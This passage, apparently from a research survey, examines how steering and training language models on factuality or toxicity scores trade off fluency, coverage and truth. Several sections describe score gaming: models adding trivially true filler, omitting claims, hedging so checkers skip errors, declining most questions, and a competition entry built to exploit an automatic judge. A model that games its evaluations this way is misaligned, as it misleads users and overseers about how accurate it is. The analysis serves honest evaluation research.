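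Researchers therefore also measure repetition, often with distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the number of words in the text. "The book is the best book" has four different words out of six, so its distinct-1 is 0.67. A jumble of unrelated words with no repeats would score 1, the maximum. Neither measure shows whether the text is true.

### A trade-off measured on toxicity

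The best-known measurements come from older work on toxicity and sentiment. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic language using two small language models, one trained on toxic comments and the other on harmless comments. The method adds α times the difference between the two models' logits to the generator's logits, so α corresponds to β. GeDi, an earlier method, applies Bayes' rule to every possible next token.

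The systems generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The researchers scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier, and measured their perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model. They tested PPLM on only 1,000 prompts because it was slow.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
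| GPT-2, unsteered | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.58 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.58 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.62 |
| DExperts, large | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.58 |

GeDi more than halved the toxicity rate but more than doubled perplexity. Its distinct-1 score was the highest in the table, perhaps because odd word choices also count as variety. DExperts reduced toxicity further and raised perplexity much less, so the trade-off depends on the method as well as on the strength of steering.

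People rated DExperts as fluent as unsteered GPT-2, despite its higher perplexity. Their ratings did reflect a larger difference in perplexity when the systems steered positive prompts towards negative sentiment. GeDi's perplexity was 84 and DExperts' was 46, and people found GeDi's text much less fluent. Liu and colleagues also varied α, the steering strength, and found that above about 3.2, the same loss of fluency brought a smaller gain in sentiment control.

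*Commitment Before Realization* (2026) found a similar pattern in diffusion language models, which fill in a text's tokens over several rounds instead of from left to right. The guidance came from the model itself, not an external classifier. On all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5, below its level without guidance. At a weight of 4, it was 3.6 to 11.2 times the minimum. When the task was to include five given words, success rose from 32% without guidance to 65% at a weight of 0.5, but was only 60% at a weight of 4. Light steering can therefore improve both control and fluency, but heavier steering can reduce fluency without improving control any further.

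### When the score and the readers disagree

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared automatic toxicity scores with human judgement as steering grew stronger in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They reduced toxicity in a 1.4-billion-parameter model by filtering its training data, using a classifier to choose among up to four samples, and applying PPLM. With 25 continuations per toxic prompt, combining the strictest data filter with the sample filter cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 87% to 8%, as scored by Perspective API.

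People also found the steered text less toxic on average, so the improvement was real. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most of the text that Perspective API still scored as highly toxic to be harmless. In one filtered model's output, 30% of the continuations with toxicity scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Steering can increase the share of flagged texts that are harmless, even if the classifier never changes. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 100 texts, of which 80 are toxic and 20 harmless, and steering removes 90% of the toxic ones but only 10% of the harmless ones. Of the 26 flagged texts left, 18 are harmless. The same could happen with a factuality classifier. Once steering has removed the errors that the classifier can detect, many of the claims it still rejects may be true, and stronger steering would mostly suppress those true claims.

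Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the text for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt. The ratings differed from the unsteered model's by at most four percentage points. The damage looked greater when measured by likelihood. The strictest data filter made the model about as bad at predicting ordinary web text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Likelihood can get worse without any loss of fluency, because it measures how well the model predicts what people write, including toxic text.

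The same measure can also miss serious damage. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, Welbl and colleagues show that it can raise the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by at most

−(1/n) · ln ε

where n is the length of the text in tokens. A filter that discards 99% of all 100-token texts about female actors raises the loss on them by at most 0.046, which is less than a 5% rise in perplexity. The system would almost have stopped writing about them, but its perplexity would hardly change.

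### Fluency under factuality guidance

Harary and colleagues measured this trade-off for faithfulness in 2025 experiments. Their system adds λ · log(p/(1 − p)) to a token's logit, where λ = 5 and p is the classifier's probability that the prefix extended with that token is faithful. It does this only when p is below a chosen threshold of 0.5, so the adjustment is always a penalty and tokens with p ≥ 0.5 keep their original logits.

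Harary and colleagues measured fluency with MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection written by people. On BBC articles, steering lowered the smallest Llama model's MAUVE score from 91.4 to 89.6. In every other comparison, the score fell by at most 0.5 points. There is no sign of the damage that GeDi caused, although MAUVE can miss a few broken sentences in a large collection, and they did not ask people to rate fluency.

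Stronger intervention did cause damage. In the tuning results below, MiniCheck measures faithfulness and ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary.

| Threshold | MiniCheck, CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-L | MiniCheck, BBC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.2 | 17.0 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
| 0.5 | 80.7 | 16.9 | 76.3 | 13.6 |
| 0.7 | 69.9 | 15.8 | 60.2 | 13.0 |
| 1.0 | 87.9 | 16.0 | 79.4 | 12.1 |

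At a threshold of 1.0, the system also rewards tokens that the classifier rates highly. This gave the highest faithfulness scores but lowered ROUGE-L, and Harary and colleagues report that it visibly damaged the summaries.

The poor results at 0.7 probably come from the formula, which favours doubtful tokens over well-supported ones. At that threshold, a token with p = 0.69 gets a bonus that multiplies its odds by about 55, while a token with p = 0.71 gets nothing.

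Harary and colleagues examined 30 unfaithful prefixes that their classifier wrongly accepted and 30 faithful ones that it wrongly rejected. They attributed a third of the wrong acceptances to wording or structure shared with the source, and some of the wrongly rejected prefixes were paraphrases. Steering with such a classifier may encourage copying, but they did not measure copying.

### Faithfulness by copying

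A summary that repeats its source's sentences is almost always faithful. *FEQA* (2020) reported that errors became more frequent as summaries became more abstractive, or reworded the source more. The pattern persists with newer models and checkers. In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), summaries made of extracted sentences had the highest MiniCheck scores, although MiniCheck's tendency to reject paraphrases may explain part of the difference.

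*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) relies entirely on encouraging copying and uses no classifier. At each step, it looks up which tokens follow the previous token anywhere in the source and adds a fixed bonus to those tokens' logits. For Llama 3.1 8B the bonus was 3, which multiplies a token's odds by about 20.

People compared 50 pairs of summaries written with and without the BLooP bonus. They judged the BLooP summary more faithful in nine pairs (18%), less faithful in four (8%) and equally faithful in the rest. This is weak evidence of a gain, because 13 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time. The readers saw no difference in readability in any pair, but copying increased. With the bonus, Llama's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories matched only half as many of the new words that human summarisers had introduced. Readers who are asked only about fluency may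 not notice that a system has started to copy.

### The trade-off curve

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) compared each system with a control that copied equally often, to tell better summarising from extra copying. To build the controls, they sorted training examples by the share of summary words that came from the source, divided them into quarters, and trained a BART summariser on each quarter without any special method for improving faithfulness. Three people judged each of 200 summaries per system.

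Plotting the controls' faithfulness against their copying gives a curve. A system above the curve has made a real gain, because it is more faithful than a control that copies as much, while a system on the curve is only as faithful as that control. The results below are for headlines written from the first sentence of a news story. The last column is linearly interpolated between the controls.

| System | Words from source | Judged faithful | Curve at the same level of copying |
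|---|---|---|---|
| Control, least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | |
| Control, second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | |
| Control, third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | |
| Control, most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | |
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training with DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Two training methods for making a summariser more faithful, Loss Truncation and training with DAE, each beat ordinary training by at least three points in faithfulness, but neither rose above the curve. Ladhak and colleagues' headline results don't quite support their conclusion that such gains come mainly from copying. Loss Truncation copied 3.4 points more than ordinary training, which corresponds to a gain of only about 0.6 points on the curve, but it gained 3.8. Ordinary training scored unusually low for its level of copying,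 and Loss Truncation mostly made up that deficit.

The selector, a form of reranking, takes one headline from each control, discards those that a version of FactCC retrained on human judgements flags as unfaithful, and returns the remaining headline that copies least. It scored about 2.5 points above the curve. With 200 headlines, that difference could be chance, but the selector also beat the curve on how-to articles.

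When human judgements replaced FactCC, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, with almost the same level of copying. This figure is somewhat inflated because the headlines were chosen and scored using the same judgements. Even so, the pool usually contained a faithful headline that copied little, but FactCC often failed to select it.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, drew curves without retraining. During decoding, they multiplied the probability of a summary by

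2^(−L²/h²)

for each copied passage of length L. With h = 4, copying four words in a row halves the probability, and copying eight in a row divides it by 16. Two separate four-word passages divide it by only four. Using the inverse of the formula rewards copying instead. Workers judged 10,200 summaries made with different settings, including these from two BART models:

| Setting | Abstractiveness, CNN/Daily Mail | Judged faithful | Abstractiveness, BBC | Judged faithful |
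|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying (h = 2) | 9.7% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 51.7% |
| No adjustment | 17.6% | 91.2% | 80.8% | 45.3% |
| Penalty, h = 4 | 43.5% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 43.7% |
| Penalty, h = 2 | 70.8% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 40.7% |

Each model became less faithful as it copied less, but their curves differed greatly. At 50% abstractiveness, the trend lines put faithfulness at 84.4% for the CNN and Daily Mail model and 56.7% for the BBC model, a gap that more copying could not close.

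The lookahead method of Wan and colleagues raised the share of fully factual BBC summaries by 13 points but lowered abstractiveness by 7.3%. On the BBC curve, that much extra copying corresponds to a gain of about six points, so copying may explain almost half of the improvement. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different raters and questions.

Developers could test a classifier the same way, by running the unsteered generator with several strengths of copying reward, having people judge the outputs, and checking whether the classifier-steered system lies above the resulting curve. If it doesn't, a simple bonus for copying would do as well with much less computation.

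### When copying is a fair price

Dreyer and colleagues also propose a single score that gives faithfulness twice the weight of abstractiveness. The CNN and Daily Mail model scores 74.7 with the strong penalty and 66.7 with no adjustment, although the penalty raised the share of unfaithful summaries from 9% to 23%. The unadjusted model scores higher only when faithfulness has more than about 3.7 times the weight of abstractiveness. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that no weight is correct in general.

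A higher classifier weight is easy to defend for a medical or legal summary. Changing "may" to "shall" in a contract turns a permission into a duty, and a reworded dosing instruction can harm a patient. Readers of such documents often need the exact wording, so copying does them little harm. Copying is a much bigger problem when the summary is meant to explain a diagnosis in plain language or combine findings from several reports.

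Copied text can still mislead. A summary might quote "The patient should take 10 mg daily" exactly from a letter whose next sentence withdraws the instruction. An entailment model that compares the summary with one source sentence at a time would give it a nearly perfect score.

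## Omission, filler and hedging

A system that answers from its own knowledge has no source to copy, but it can still raise its factuality score without correcting a single error. It only has to change which claims the checker counts. If a checker supports S of an answer's claims and rejects the other U, factual precision is

S / (S + U)

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, seven true and three false, and the checker judges every claim it counts correctly.

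| Change to the answer | Supported | Rejected | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Correct one error | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Delete three true claims and two false ones | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Add five filler claims | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| Hedge two false claims so that the checker skips them | 7 | 1 | 87.5% |

A filler claim is a true statement that does not help answer the question, such as "Mary Shelley was a person". Correction, deletion and filler all score 80%, although filler leaves all three errors in place. Hedging scores highest, even though both hedged errors remain in the text. The checker made no mistakes here, so a more accurate one would give the same scores.

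Deleting claims raises an answer's precision whenever those claims are less accurate than the answer as a whole, so a system scored only on precision can keep improving its score by deleting its least accurate claims. For example, if four claims have 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% chances of being true, the answer's expected precision is about 81%. Deleting the least likely claim raises it to about 88%, deleting the next least likely raises it to 92.5%, and keeping only the most likely claim raises it to 95%.

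### Why short answers score well

Adding claims that are mostly true can still lower a text's precision. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's 500-word biographies scored four points lower on precision than its 100-word ones. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, and the long biographies include the facts in the short ones, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words were true.

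The decline was smaller for descriptions of things and concepts, from 98.1% to 96.9%. Length by itself did little to reduce accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues put either 100 or 400 words about a person's early life before a 200-word section on their career, the career section was about 92% accurate both times. Short answers score well mainly because the model can fill them with the facts it is most likely to get right.

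Short answers are also more likely to be entirely correct by chance. If every claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, 59% of answers with five claims will be entirely correct, compared with 0.5% of answers with 50 claims. A reranker that picks the highest precision from a pool of short and long answers will therefore tend to pick short ones, even if their claims are no more reliable.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They had Llama-3.1-8B write ten answers to each training question, kept the answer with the highest VeriScore precision, and retrained the model on the selected answers. Across six sets of questions, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selection may not explain the whole fall, since the retrained model also learned to reason before answering.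 Steering doesn't always reduce the number of supported claims, since SHARS, the sentence-rejection method, increased it.

### Training on the score

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model directly on a factuality score. This is evidence about training, not decode-time steering, but the score is of the same kind, and training can push towards it much harder than a choice among ten answers can. Their full reward was

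S/(S + U + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · R

The first term is close to factual precision. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. R is 1 if a small language model chooses the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers call R relevance, though it also covers general quality. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

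| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

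Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but it lowered the answers' win rate as judged by GPT-4o. Adding the reward for detail further increased precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell again. The researchers read the answers and found general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

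The relevance term raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. Some recovery was expected, because the reward and the evaluation used different judges but nearly the same question. The study had no human raters, so GPT-4o may sometimes have preferred the original model's answers for their false but interesting details.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with Qwen3-8B in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Training the model on VeriScore reduced the share of unsupported claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, but it also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. The trained model wrote irrelevant facts and broad, trivially true statements.

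Their alternative scores an answer 1 if a checker finds no contradiction with the retrieved evidence, and 0 otherwise. Filler cannot raise this score, because adding true statements does not offset a contradiction. The share of unsupported claims fell to 37.5%, and the AlpacaEval score stayed at 53.9. Omission can still raise the score, and answers became very short and uninformative when the penalty for departing from the original model was too weak.

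With a suitable penalty, the number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims the model dropped were wrong. A shorter answer can therefore be an improvement if it keeps most of the correct claims.

### Obvious and repeated claims

Repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would earn a perfect score for factual precision. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to write obvious or repetitive statements, and these models reached over 80% factual precision with almost no substantial knowledge in the text.

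Their remedy filters the claims before the checker sees them. It starts from a list of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as that the person exists or breathes, and gives each claim c the weight

−log P(c | obvious statements)

A claim that is 99% likely given the obvious statements has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. The filter then finds the sets of claims in which no claim implies another, and keeps the one with the greatest total weight. This removes repetition and most truisms. It would not remove the facts about immigration law, which can't be predicted from the existence of Leon Wildes, so the method also allows a separate test of relevance.

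Repetition matters less in text not selected for precision. *DnDScore* (2024) applied the same filter to ordinary model output and reported that FActScore changed by at most two percent in most versions of the pipeline and by almost four percent in one.

The checker can also create filler. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example in which SAFE extracted four overlapping claims about one museum, from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. If the last claim alone were false, the passage would still score 75%.

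### Scores that reward coverage

An obvious repair is to score recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes, along with precision. VeriScore uses a measure called F1@K, which it takes from SAFE. With P for precision, it sets

R = min(S/K, 1) and F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

where K is the number of supported claims that counts as complete. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that a group of models made on the same kind of task. The table applies this to the ten-claim answer with K = 10. The last column instead measures recall against ten reference facts, and assumes that each true claim in the original answer covers one of them and that the correction covers another.

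| Change to the answer | Precision | F1@K | F1 with reference facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Correct one error | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Delete three true and two false claims | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Add five filler claims | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Hedge two false claims | 0.875 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Deleting claims lowers F1@K sharply, but adding filler raises it more than correcting an error does, because any supported claim counts towards K. The metric can also penalise short answers to questions that need only a brief reply. On FreshQA, where most questions are of this kind, GPT-4o had a higher share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku (74.7% against 72.7%) but a lower VeriScore, because it made 3.4 claims per answer and K was 4. Haiku made 5.5, many of them background information.

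Measuring recall against a list of reference facts reduces the incentive to add filler, since filler no longer raises recall. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) build such a list by retrieving documents for each question and extracting facts from them. A language model rates each fact's relevance to the question and importance to the topic, and recall can then give the important facts more weight. Jafari et al. object to setting K from the models' own output, since the right amount of detail depends on the question.

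This works only if the list is good. Every model that Jafari and colleagues tested had a precision below 15% on biographies, and the evidence neither supported nor contradicted most claims. The retrieved documents probably left out many true facts. Steering by this score would favor text that repeats the retrieved documents and leaves out other facts, even true ones.

### Accuracy against coverage at decode time

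In 2025 experiments on describing images, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, put coverage into the steering score itself. Their generator, LLaVA-1.5, writes 30 candidates for the next sentence. The system keeps the one with the highest value of

w · (accuracy score) + (1 − w) · (coverage score)

and repeats this until the description ends. The accuracy score comes from a model trained to prefer descriptions without invented objects. The coverage score uses an object detector to estimate how many of the objects in the image the text mentions. COCO and AMBER are two collections of images with known contents.

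| Decoding | Invented objects, COCO | Objects covered, COCO | Invented objects, AMBER | Objects covered, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, unsteered | 15.1% | 81.3% | 7.6% | 49.3% |
| w = 1 (accuracy only) | 4.5% | 76.0% | 3.4% | 52.4% |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% | 4.4% | 60.8% |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% | 6.5% | 63.8% |
| w = 0 (coverage only) | 24.2% | 85.2% | 14.8% | 64.3% |

Steering for accuracy alone removed about 70% of the invented objects on COCO but lowered coverage by five points. The descriptions grew from 90 to 96 words on average, so a check on length would not have revealed the omissions. On AMBER, coverage rose. Mañas and colleagues think the results differ because COCO images contain about twice as many objects as AMBER images.

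The loss of coverage was avoidable on COCO too. At w = 0.25, the system invented about half as many objects as greedy decoding and covered just as many real ones. Accuracy-only steering changed both measures less with Llama-3.2-Vision, a newer model, cutting invented objects on COCO from 5.8% to 4.4% and coverage from 71.5% to 69.5%.

One of the paper's examples also shows the wording becoming vaguer. The unsteered model described a brown bear near two frisbees. With steering at w = 1, the model correctly described an otter, but the frisbees became "two circular objects". A vague phrase is less likely to be wrong than a specific one, so an accuracy score tends to favour it. The researchers picked this example by hand and counted objects rather than vague phrases, so the paper doesn't show how often steering makes the wording vaguer.

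### When "no comment" counts as true

The extreme form of omission is to give no answer. TruthfulQA, the test on which GopherCite did poorly, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, point out that a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful under this definition, so they also measure whether an answer is informative. Menick and colleagues gave their raters the same rule, with "I have no comment" as an example of a truthful but uninformative answer.

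With a prompt that encouraged it to be helpful and truthful, GPT-3 gave true answers 58% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time. The person who served as a baseline scored 94% and 87%. Changing the prompt had a large effect on how often GPT-3 was truthful, but not on how often it was both truthful and informative. Much of the gain in truthfulness must therefore have come from uninformative answers.

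These results are from 2021, and current models are far more capable, but the rule would still affect a reranker in the same way. If a verifier scores only truthfulness and one candidate is "I have no comment", no other candidate can score higher.

### What a checker does with "may"

A hedge lets a system mention a claim without fully asserting it. How the hedge affects the score depends on how the checker turns sentences into claims. Suppose both hedged errors in the ten-claim answer have the form "Frankenstein may have first appeared in 1816".

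| What the checker does | Claim it checks | Precision of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the sentence | None | 87.5% (7 of 8) |
| Removes the hedge | Frankenstein first appeared in 1816 | 70% (7 of 10) |
| Keeps the hedge and accepts the claim | Frankenstein may have first appeared in 1816 | 90% (9 of 10) |

VeriScore instructs the extracting model to leave out hypotheticals. In a worked example, a sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett and adds that NBA history "might have been different" had he played elsewhere. The correct output contains only the quotation. The treatment of a hedged claim such as "may have first appeared in 1816" depends on the extracting model.

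Chen, Asai and colleagues use nearly the opposite rule in their evaluation. For phrases such as "may be" and "might be", they ask for the factual association behind the hedge if documents or users commonly report it. The same hedged error can therefore count under one rule but not the other.

However, removing the hedge changes the meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that if the original text is true, every claim extracted from it must be true. "The book may have appeared in 1816" can be true, given what the writer knew, even if the book did not appear that year. An extractor that follows this rule therefore has to keep the hedge, which leaves the checker with a claim that is very hard to refute.

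"Reportedly" raises a similar problem, which neither set of instructions covers. "Frankenstein reportedly appeared in 1816" is true if anyone reported that date. A checker that keeps the word could accept the sentence because of one mistaken web page, while a checker that drops it would check the date and reject the sentence.

Vague wording can also keep a claim from being scored. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI news reporting, drops any claim that is not specific enough to verify independently. This is reasonable for evaluation, since nobody can usefully check "the book appeared some time ago", but it lets a system avoid a rejection by leaving out the date.

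If a vague claim gets through, its effect depends on what the checker counts as an error. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided, some because the wording was too general. VeriScore counts undecided claims as unsupported, so vagueness lowers the score, but a checker that penalises only contradictions would let all the undecided claims pass.

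### Judges that penalise doubt

Some classifiers have the opposite bias and mark down an answer for expressing doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers whose correctness people had already judged. The judge models were given the question, a reference answer and the answer to mark. The table covers answers written by GPT-4.

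| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain | Hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of correct answers when they contained a hedge, even though it was given the right answer. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more lenient on hedged answers, accepting more of both the correct and incorrect ones. People's accuracy barely changed, at 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

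A reranker with this bias favours confident candidates. If GPT-4o's verdicts on two answers are independent, it accepts the correct one and rejects the wrong one in 76% of pairs when neither is hedged, but in 61% when only the correct one is hedged. Most of the difference comes from ties, where both answers get the same verdict and the system would have to choose between them some other way.

In a second test, Llama-3-70B chose between answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. The stronger model won 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% once its answers contained hedges. This drop overstates the number of mistakes, because a judge can reasonably prefer the more confident answer when both are right. The judges are also old models, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive to hedging, so current verifiers may do better.

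The experiment added hedges regardless of whether the answers were correct, so they carried no information about accuracy and a good judge should ignore them. When a writer hedges only the claims that are likely to be wrong, the hedges are evidence about accuracy, and a judge that ignores them loses useful information.

### Honest uncertainty and evasion

A hedge is informative if its strength matches the claim's chance of being false. Claims marked "possibly" should be false more often than claims marked "probably", and both more often than plain statements. Suppose four systems each make the same 100 claims, of which 86 are true, and a checker skips every hedged claim.

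| System | Plain claims (true) | Hedged claims (true) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 100 (86) | 0 | 86% |
| Hedges at random | 80 (69) | 20 (17) | 86% |
| Hedges its weakest claims | 80 (76) | 20 (10) | 95% |
| Hedges most claims | 40 (39) | 60 (47) | 97.5% |

When the evaluator skips hedged claims, the system that hedges its weakest claims scores higher than the one that hedges at random, as it should. But the system that hedges most of its claims, including 47 true ones, scores highest. Its reader learns little from a hedge, because 78% of the hedged claims are true. To distinguish useful hedging from excessive hedging, the evaluator has to remove the hedges, check those claims too, and compare their accuracy with that of the unhedged claims.

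A score could also reward honest hedging directly. If the checker is set to treat "probably" as a probability of 75%, the penalty can be the squared difference between 0.75 and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the real chance of being right. The penalty is 0.06 for a true claim hedged with "probably", 0.56 for a false claim hedged the same way, and 1 for a false claim stated plainly. However, people disagree about the probabilities that words like "probably" express.

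The clearest evidence of informative uncertainty comes from training. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a binary reward that gives "I don't know" the same score of 1 as a correct answer, so a model could earn the full reward by never answering, but theirs still answered many questions. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B declined 55% of the questions after training, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Their figures imply that wrong answers fell from 71% of all questions to 27%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. Roughly one in 20 of the new refusals replaced a correct answer, compared with more than one in five if the model had refused at random.

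The result was less clear-cut on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The model declined 27.5% of the questions, and about one in six of the new refusals replaced a correct answer, compared with about half for random refusal. In both cases, the model was more likely to decline questions it would have answered incorrectly. The penalty for departing from the original model probably helped by discouraging refusals where the model was already confident in its answer.

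There is little direct evidence on how decode-time steering affects hedging. Mañas and colleagues measured coverage but not expressions of doubt, and the 2024 study used language models only to grade finished answers. Suppose a generator about to date Frankenstein begins a plain statement 95% of the time and a hedged one 5% of the time. A classifier scores the plain opening 0.5, because the generator often gets the year wrong, and the hedged one 0.95, because the checker that supplied its training labels ignores hedged statements. Weighted decoding with β = 2 raises the hedged share from 5% to 16%, and β = 5 raises it to 57%. With a classifier that penalized hedges as much as GPT-4o did, the same method would remove them, including those that warned the reader of a real error.

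## Telling gains in truth from gains in score

A factuality score can rise because a system corrects errors, but also because it omits claims, adds filler, hedges or makes errors that the classifier misses. The score is least informative when the classifier that steered the system also grades it. Take the earlier filter, which accepts 90% of true statements and 20% of false ones. If half of a generator's answers are true and the system returns only those that pass, 82% of what it returns is true. Three judges would report three different gains:

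| Judge | Before steering | After steering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 50% | 82% | 32 points |
| The steering classifier | 55% | 100% | 45 points |
| A classifier with the same error rates but independent errors | 55% | 77% | 22 points |

The steering classifier would report 100% even if it accepted true and false answers equally often, because the system returns only what it accepts. The independent judge reports too small a gain because of its own errors, but this is easy to correct. If a judge accepts a share t of true answers and a share f of false ones, both before and after steering, then

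real gain = measured gain / (t − f)

which here is 22/0.7, or about 32 points. The correction fails if the judge shares the classifier's blind spots. Steering then fills the output with false answers that the judge is unusually likely to accept, and f rises.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, measured the circular case in document search. They took the systems entered in a 2024 competition and reranked each system's results with UMBRELA, a language-model program that grades how relevant a passage is to a query. Reranking consistently improved the results according to human graders, but UMBRELA's own grades exaggerated the gain. It scored twelve of the reranked systems above 0.95 out of 1, while people scored the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72.

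A related judge can cause the same problem. One competition entry, designed by its team to exploit automatic grading, ranked passages using GPT-4o with a different prompt from UMBRELA's. It placed 5th under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under human grades, although people graded only 27 queries. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) therefore advises against using an automatic judge that is also part of the system being tested, or closely related to part of it.

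*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge may be too similar to the metric used to choose the outputs, even if it has a different name and design. The study used COMET, the translation metric that missed wrong numbers, to choose among 20 translations from English to Chinese. COMET's score rose by 1.2 points, and two other learned metrics from the same family rose by about 0.7. Two metrics that count matching words or characters fell by about four points. Those simpler metrics also give lower scores to good paraphrases, so their fall doesn't prove that the translations got worse. But human ratings showed the same distortion in COMET's scores. LettucePrevent's automatic judge may have the same problem, because it belongs to the same family as the detector that did the steering.

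### Five factuality methods on one model

Published gains are hard to compare when each paper uses its own model, questions and judge. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, from October 2026, reran five methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the reinforcement-learning method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, here called FactGRPO. All five train the generator and none acts at decode time, but the results are still relevant to steering because the methods optimise scores much like those a verifier assigns.

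The researchers first rebuilt each method in its original setting and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. FLAME improved the factual precision of biographies by about half as much as published, and the researchers could not reproduce its claim of no loss in helpfulness. FactAlign's released model made fewer unsupported claims per answer than the model it started from (12.0 against 14.7) and slightly more supported ones.

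On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the accuracy of KnowRL's released model also rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published gain, but its correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy here counts only the questions the model attempted, and the share it declined rose from 10% to 93%.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and used greedy decoding for every resulting model. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore checked the long ones.

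| Model | TruthfulQA, correct | SimpleQA, declined | Biographies, precision | Supported claims per biography | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.6% | 81.2% | 35.1% | 12.0 | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 85.1% | 33.8% | 10.6 | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 81.3% | 34.3% | 11.7 | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 82.2% | 28.1% | 11.3 | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 41.4% | 34.2% | 10.1 | 30.1% |
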